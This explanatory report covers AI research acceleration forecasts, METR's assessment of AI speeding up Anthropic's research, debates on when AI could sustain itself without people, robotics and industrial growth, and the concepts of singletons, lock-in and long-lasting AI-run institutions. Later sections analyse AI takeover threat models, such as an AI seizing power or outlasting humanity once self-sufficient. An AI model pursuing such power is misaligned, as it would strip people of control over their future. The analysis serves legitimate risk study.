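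The AI Futures Project starts from research taste instead. It combines three estimates: how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. It then asks whether taste alone, with no more chips and no better coding, would make the doublings come faster. (These are doublings of the speed-up that AI gives to research, not of software efficiency.)

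With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, as it would in Davidson and Houlden's formula with an *r* of about 0.79. But the settings are uncertain. Progress accelerates in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it accelerates at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*. The median settings are just below the point where an explosion would occur, so they don't settle whether there would be one.

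Progress could be quick even without acceleration from taste, because new chips and better coding also contribute in the full model. With the same settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips and automate the wider economy.

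These results depend most on how quickly AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo set this parameter at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. If Kokotajlo's value is replaced with Lifland's and nothing else changes, getting from automated coder to superintelligence takes 1.75 years instead of 1.

In August, Lifland raised his value to 2.3 because of unpublished work by P-Zero Research. According to the AI Futures Project, the preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The result may not extend to choosing which questions to research, because METR's staff later found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

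### How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Until recently, most of the evidence came from the AI companies' own staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

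In its next public estimate, in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much smaller effect.

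METR then studied the company for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR examined training compute, staffing, and scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

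The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

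According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR says its own estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

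Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. The 80% figure is the hardest to check, because judging what caused the acceleration requires the redacted evidence, while anyone can dispute how to draw a line through benchmark scores.

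Employees give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR calls this very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work has to keep pace with the code, then even instant coding can at most double their output, according to the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name. One participant in that discussion says his team now tests product ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before.

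### Assistants and researchers

METR's interviews suggest that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people. On Anthropic's own index, AI plays a larger role. In September, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, one level above "AI collaborates" on the company's scale. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and supervising an AI's work can still involve making the hardest decisions.

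OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to study. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to complete most four- to eight-hour tasks on their own, so the system evidently needs a lot of help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined work by giving Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they fit the AI Futures Model's distinction between coding, which the agents could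 do, and research taste, which they apparently lacked.

Naam presents evidence that OpenAI's agents have become reliable much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. This does not directly contradict METR's finding, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

The two findings may also be compatible. A researcher can benefit from an assistant that fails half the time by keeping the good results and discarding the rest, provided the failures are obvious and waste few resources. Anthropic's research could therefore have sped up considerably while agents became only slightly more reliable. But a company that wants to do without its researchers needs AI that detects its own failures, and slow growth in reliability would delay the development of such AI even if the assistants kept improving.

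### The forecasters' latest dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates earlier several times in 2026. The change is larger than it looks, because the previous dates were for the automated coder and the latest are for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
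| Before April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

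The April changes, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains, came mostly from faster growth in METR's time horizons. In August, the group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the programmers at an AI company. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at the automated coder milestone, and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

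$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These estimates put the milestone about 21 months later, in May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the high end of an earlier METR study, the date would move to about May 2029. If it were 4, as Anthropic's employees reported in April, the date would be about September 2027. The doubling time is no more certain than today's uplift, since it relies partly on two staff surveys, one of which reported heavy users' median answer and the other an average.

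The November change came mainly from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Adding four-fifths of METR's extra 0.9 to 1 gives the same number. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because extra productivity doesn't give the company more chips. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%.

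They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May. Simpler methods, such as extending Anthropic's index of automated work or its employees' reported productivity, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The February date warrants caution. When an observation has a 4% chance under a model, the few simulations that match it tend to have extreme settings, which also produce extreme forecasts. The model may instead be wrong about how AI speeds up research before full automation. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but several depend on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

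Others expected less acceleration too. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The blogger himself was not surprised, because the companies had been describing much the same thing for months. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

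A September paper by more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is an easier target than replacing every researcher at a company, yet the date is later than most of those from the AI Futures Project's methods. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

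The AI Futures Project's forecast dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group wants the industry to slow down because it thinks no company is on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown while METR was still examining his company's data. If companies or governments agree to one, these milestones could arrive years later than forecast, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

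## When could AI keep itself running and growing without people?

A company whose AI did all its research would still need people for almost everything else. People mine the quartz for its chips, run the chip factories, maintain the power stations and replace parts that fail in the data centre. If they all stopped working, the electricity would eventually go off and the AI would stop running.

In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed measuring this dependence by how far a sector's output would fall if all the people were removed. In farming, the loss has always been 100%, because even a combine harvester harvests nothing without people. Farms also depend heavily on machines, and Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each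 other more productive.

She defines three thresholds:

- **Adequacy**: machines produce at least something without people, even if output collapses.
- **Parity**: removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, though people may still be better at many parts of the work.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would raise output, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

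A sector can't reach parity before adequacy, because no loss can be greater than 100%.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person teamed with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by playing every move their own program suggests, so the person adds expense without improving the play.

Cotra thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy. If AI agents replaced all the researchers, she expects they would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. She isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still make a little progress over several years. Nobody is likely to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

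Parity looks further off. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the current speed-up implies that removing AI would cut progress by about 41%, back to its old pace, while removing the researchers would probably still cut it by close to 100%. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She places that point somewhat beyond parity.

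AI production covers everything needed to build and run AI, from chip factories and their suppliers to power plants. It is still at the same stage as farming. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from far less data than today's systems need. AI production would then pass the same three thresholds, mainly as companies deployed the AI and built enough robots for it to use.

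### What would self-sufficient AI have to do?

Cotra's best-known milestone is similar to adequacy in AI production. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she asks whether AI systems, with their machines and industry, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

The most urgent job would be to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centres, and eventually replace them all. The AI systems might at first grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, they would need more hardware, so they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution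 and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know now.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. Even if AI could do all the work needed to keep itself running, people might still be building and repairing the power stations. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots to take over their work before the grid failed. There may also be a period when nobody knows whether AI is self-sufficient, because a few people still do odd jobs and it isn't clear how hard they would be to replace.

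Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because the industry likes new technology and regulators watch it less closely than they watch consumer businesses. Anyone who doubts that timeline disagrees with her about something important. Her reasons apply better to AI laboratories than to mines or power companies, but she replies that AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers.

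She prefers this milestone to AGI because people can argue endlessly about whether AGI already exists. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified. Phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean different things to different readers, whereas it is fairly clear what it would mean for AI to survive a plague that killed everyone in early 2036. The milestone also bears directly on human extinction, because AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon stop running too. (It might still seize power earlier, while it depended on people.)

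In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

### Why Lee expects it to take much longer

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will be able to keep itself running and growing without people within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discuss why they disagree.

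Lee's view comes partly from writing about robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He suspects that repairs, staff and thin profits held them back. Once a humanoid robot has all the physical abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach the 100 million or a billion cheap, durable ones he expects AI would need.

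He doesn't think such a prototype is close. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Cotra suspects the main problem is controlling robots rather than building their bodies, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

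Lee's second objection concerns tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on this work, because chip production can't keep up with demand. She also expects AI to become better at working things out by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automation would speed up the factories much, since he assumes they have already automated most of the routine work.

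The example of specialists vanishing is a weaker objection to Cotra's forecast than it first seems. She expects companies to automate over ten years, while specialists are still there to demonstrate the work and correct the AI's mistakes, so the AI wouldn't have to start from textbooks.

Cotra sees supply chains as a harder problem. A modern economy depends on many small jobs in different places, such as replacing cables on telephone poles or fixing a fault at a mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of the work at each site and still need someone nearby for the rest. Few of these jobs would justify training a robot specifically for them. Her answer is general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time.

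Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI would need before it could do without them. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and suggests that a few thousand might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher than that. He accepts that AI could run a society a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, if those workers wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces, though he hopes people would refuse.

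Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Neither has much evidence on this point, and their disagreement about it accounts for some of the gap between their forecasts.

### What can robots do in 2026?

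The supply-chain argument depends on whether robots can handle places and objects they haven't practised with. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) call this ability "transfer" and identify it as the main bottleneck. They rated the best robot they could find for each of a range of tasks, excluding machines that follow a fixed script or have a human operator.

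| Task | Stage reached by February 2026 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a person |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Serious limits in the lab | Usually three to five times slower, often unreliable |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Serious limits in the lab | No robot has tried the whole task |
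| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A person still does the screwing |

Speed is a smaller problem, because a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. But maintaining a data centre is more like connecting cables in a cramped case than picking items in a warehouse, where the company can design the building around the robot. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids connect flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive, but work on a production line is much the same every time.

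Tests show that these skills are fragile when a robot's surroundings change. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, tested four general-purpose robot control systems, and all four did worse in unfamiliar conditions. One system's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), such systems usually cope better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a moved camera or a different starting position. More training data would probably help, but it is expensive to collect in the physical world. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), how fast robotics advances will partly depend on the supply of good data.

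The much-quoted figure that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks comes from a simulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls these "real household tasks" and compares the 12% with 89.4% on a simulated test called RLBench. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to BEHAVIOR-1K, where the top team completed 12.4% of tasks. The full title of BEHAVIOR-1K, listed in *MESA* (2026), shows that it is also a simulation. The gap is therefore between simple and complicated simulated tasks, and real homes could be harder still.

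Reports on how long humanoid robots can run are mixed. Humanoid.guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026), from an industry summit in September, says two manufacturers reported that motors overheat after two or three hours. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* (2026) reports that an AGIBOT humanoid worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break, with a 99.9% success rate. The second result suggests that overheating can be solved for at least some jobs, but it comes from one robot on one line.

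MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Chinese companies made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world total. That puts world production at roughly 14,000. If production doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total would pass one million in 2031, 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2041. At that rate, the millions of robots Cotra has in mind could exist within ten years, but Lee's 100 million could not. Durability has little effect on these dates unless it is very poor. Robots that lasted only a year would delay them by about a year, and robots that lasted a week would delay them by about six years.

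### The industrial explosion

Once robots can build more robots, and the factories that make them, production no longer has to wait for human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, calls this feedback loop an industrial explosion. It is the physical counterpart of AI improving its own software. Forethought expects it to start later and move more slowly than the software loop, because a company can copy a program at once but needs years to build millions of robots.

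Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. This might double each worker's output, triple it through better-run firms, and double it once more as office workers move to manual jobs, for a total gain of about ten times. The tripling is the most doubtful part because it assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best, and some of the best firms may owe their lead to equipment or location. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can together build more robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building.

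Forethought makes two estimates of how long the stock of robots and factories would take to double in the robot stage. One is based on American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note has "billions", which is evidently a slip.) At that rate, factories could produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, so it estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

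The other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average worker, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied this fast would need new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI labour shortens it to about one year.

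*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) does a similar calculation for factories. If an automated factory could build another in two years, and three-quarters of factories were making more factories, the total would double about every two and a half years.

These differences have a large effect over a decade.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 6 years, as in the latest doubling of the world's robots | 3 times |
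| 2.5 years | 16 times |
| 2 years | 32 times |
| 1 year | About 1,000 times |
| 6 months | About 1 million times |

The case for one year rather than two depends mostly on how much AI would improve management, which nobody has measured. Forethought isn't entirely consistent, since one line of its appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

Growth might also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first of those took a year, a thousandfold increase would take a little over five years, instead of the ten it would take at a constant growth rate.

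To estimate how fast industry could possibly grow, Forethought looks at animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for industry doubling every week. The comparison with animals shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. It is much weaker evidence about industry, because fruit flies find their food ready-made, while industry has to refine copper and etch chips.

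Limits on energy would eventually stop this growth on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, which leaves room for a ten-thousandfold increase, or about 13 doublings. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure allows only a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, growth would reach the limit about three years later under the first estimate than under the second. Forethought adds that industry couldn't get around this limit with nuclear power or other sources, because releasing much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on.

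Materials could run short sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough solar panels to raise energy use a hundredfold would need about 20 billion tons of copper with current designs. Known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones total about 6.6 billion tons. The Earth's crust contains far more, but in concentrations too low to be worth mining today, so industry would need better mining methods or panels that use less copper.

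Construction time would limit growth from the start. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, even without permit delays. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, one of the fastest examples, but it had an existing industrial economy to supply steel, machines and workers.

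## What would it mean to control humanity's long-run future?

A huge economic impact does not by itself amount to control over humanity's long-run future. Factories that double in number every year could belong to millions of shareholders, to one government, or to the AI systems that run them. To distinguish control from economic impact, we can ask who makes the decisions, over how much of the world, and for how long.

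Electricity reached almost the whole world, and as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted, nobody could practically undo it. But no person or group used it to choose a course for everyone else. Even its inventors had limited influence over where it led. Edison mostly made the same future arrive sooner because, as Beckstead (2013) points out in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, someone else would have invented the light bulb later if he had not.

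The rulers of a world empire would decide for everyone, but their control over the long-run future would also depend on how long they lasted. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as extremely horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover, even though many of the Reich's victims could not.

A superintelligent system might make decisions for the whole world indefinitely. Besides intelligence, it would need enough weapons, industry or influence over people to stop anyone from overruling it.

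Many real cases are matters of degree. Beckstead gives the example of the US Constitution, which a small group of men wrote and could easily have written differently, and which is hard to amend. It has shaped one country's government for more than two centuries, but it doesn't bind the rest of the world, and Americans can still change it.

### The terms and how they differ

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. A government could have such a lead and choose not to use it. Whether a lead is large enough also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that destroyed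 both civilisation and itself would have caused the worst possible disaster without achieving world domination.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over major matters such as taxes and territory. Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton by force, but one could also form peacefully. States might gradually agree to one after a terrible war, or a moral code might spread everywhere because those who follow it favour one another. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international organisations.

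Bostrom (2002) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that either annihilates intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" limits its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction counts only if it comes too early. Humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life.

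Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three kinds of existential catastrophe that don't involve early extinction. Humanity might survive but never develop the technology it could have had. It might develop that technology in a way that is hopelessly flawed from the start, or reach a good position and then ruin it permanently. "Humanity" here includes any intelligent descendants, so it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if people changed until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

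Beckstead's term "trajectory change" is broader. He pictures the future as a set of graphs that show how wealth, technology, happiness and so on develop over time. A trajectory change alters the shape of these graphs, whereas Edison moved the world along them a little faster. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example, and losing a much-loved species of dolphin would be a very small one.

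Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* defines "value lock-in" as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. *What is lock in* compares several definitions, including a narrower one from the physicist Jess Riedel, in which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists other things that could become permanent, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space.

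Karnofsky's phrase about humans no longer being the main force in world events concerns only the first of the three questions, who decides. The new main force might be one AI system or millions of competing ones, and it might not last. That is why he gave a separate probability that it could create a civilisation lasting billions of years. For the same reasons, people could lose control without anyone else gaining it.

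| Term | What it describes | Does it have to last? | Is it bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | The ability to dominate the world | No | Depends on the holder |
| Singleton | One decision-maker at the top | No, though it might | Depends on the singleton |
| Existential catastrophe | The loss of humanity's potential | Yes | Almost always |
| Trajectory change | A change in how the future unfolds | Yes | Can be either |
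| Value lock-in | Values that persist | Yes | Depends on the values |
| Humans no longer the main force | Who shapes events | No | Can be either |

### Who holds control, and is it always bad?

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It wouldn't have to run everyone's life. A machine might guarantee security and a few other basic conditions, and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it.

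Bostrom wants a good singleton because some problems may be impossible to solve while many independent powers compete. A singleton could end arms races and stop rival groups from racing to use up the resources of space. The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its reformers can point to neighbours who live better. A bad world government would face none of these pressures, because there would be no other countries. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

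People, as well as AI, could hold this kind of control. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by the AI itself. The difference matters for safety research because making AI obey its operators would help prevent an AI takeover but could make a human takeover more likely. For example, a general would be more dangerous to everyone else with AI soldiers that never refused an order.

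The word "catastrophe" also suggests more clarity than we have about how bad a given outcome would be. In a 2013 post, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead argued that people who care about the distant future should consider trajectory changes in general, not just existential catastrophes. Bostrom replied that being stuck permanently in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that his concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many plausible futures lie in between.

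They agree that much depends on whether civilisations that survive long enough tend to end up close to the best possible outcome. If so, it may not matter much which of several decent governments is in charge during the transition. Otherwise, a modest flaw in that government's values could last as long as the government does.

### Could an institution last for millions of years?

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and that AGI-based institutions could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not claim that anyone will do this. No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, so the argument depends on AI removing the usual reasons why institutions change.

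One reason is that people can't copy their values exactly. A founder can write down principles and train a successor, but the successor will understand them a little differently. Software can be copied exactly, but it is less obvious that goals can be. The text of a constitution can stay the same for a century while judges change what it means in practice. An institution could reduce this problem by storing the original AI system along with the text, and restarting it whenever people disputed what the text meant. Even then, if the builders had given the AI slightly wrong goals, exact copying would preserve those mistakes.

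Copies also decay, because storage devices fail and stray radiation changes bits. The institution can solve this by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a given year, and the institution checks its copies once a year. With one copy, a file of a trillion bits would be thoroughly scrambled after a million years. With three copies, about three million bits would be wrong. With nine, the chance of even one wrong bit would be roughly one in eight billion.

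The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Nine copies in one building could all burn in the same fire, and a saboteur with access to all nine could make the same change to each. Error correction therefore protects very well against random decay, but only partially against accidents and attacks.

Death is another source of change, because a dictator's successors often want something different. Spain had a democratic constitution just over three years after Francisco Franco's death. An AI system wouldn't age, and could be moved to new hardware when the old hardware wore out. But regimes also end when generals and officials turn against a living ruler. Finnveden and colleagues' argument therefore depends on replacing these people too, with AI systems that share the institution's goals and so have no reason to betray it. The argument is much weaker for an AI-assisted dictatorship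 that still relies on human soldiers.

The institution would also have to stop rivals from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies were good enough to prevent internal challenges. AI could watch far more people than any secret police force has. But opponents can try again after each failure, and a single success may be enough to end the institution's control. This step also assumes that the institution already dominates the world, so it can't explain how that happened.

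Some steps are better supported than others. Exact copying and error correction extend methods engineers already use. Loyal AI officials would require reliable control over AI systems' goals, and suppressing every rival would require an advantage that lasted through every later change in technology.

### How small must the yearly risk be?

If an institution has the same chance *p* of being overthrown every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is

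$$(1-p)^t$$

Even a yearly risk of 1% leaves a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium. For even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly risk must be below about one in 1.4 million. For a trillion years, it must be below about one in 1.4 trillion.

Nobody could measure a risk that small by watching a government for a few decades. The calculation makes it hard to believe that ordinary institutions, slightly improved by AI, could last for millions of years. To last that long, an institution would have to be fundamentally different, with almost all the usual causes of collapse removed.

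Plugging a best guess of the average risk into the formula, though, can greatly understate a government's chance of lasting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new world government is the ordinary kind, with a yearly risk of 1%, and a 10% chance that its security works and the yearly risk is one in ten million. The average risk is about 0.9%, and at that rate the government would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. Its actual chance is about 9%, all of it from the possibility that its security works. So the long-run odds depend almost entirely on whether extreme stability is possible, and hardly at all on how fragile an ordinary government is.

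People living under this government would find it hard to tell which kind they had. After a century without an overthrow, the chance that it was the stable kind would have risen from 10% to only about 23%.

### Would it really stay the same?

An institution that never learned would eventually make a fatal mistake, but one that kept learning might slowly change its goals, a problem called value drift. The institution could let new AI systems learn, use stored copies of older systems to check them, and shut down any that had drifted. But a copy stored in the institution's first year would have to judge questions that didn't exist when it was built, such as how the founders' property laws apply to a kind of mind nobody had imagined. The stored copies would always give the same answer to the same question, but the founders might not have agreed with it.

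Natural disasters are a smaller problem than they might seem. In 2002, Bostrom cited an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution could collapse no more than once every 1.4 million years on average, so it would need to survive most such impacts. It could do this by keeping copies and factories in many places, and by deflecting asteroids that it saw coming. The sun may make the Earth uninhabitable after about a billion years, so lasting for trillions of years would require leaving the planet. Aliens are also a possible threat, but there is no useful estimate of the risk.

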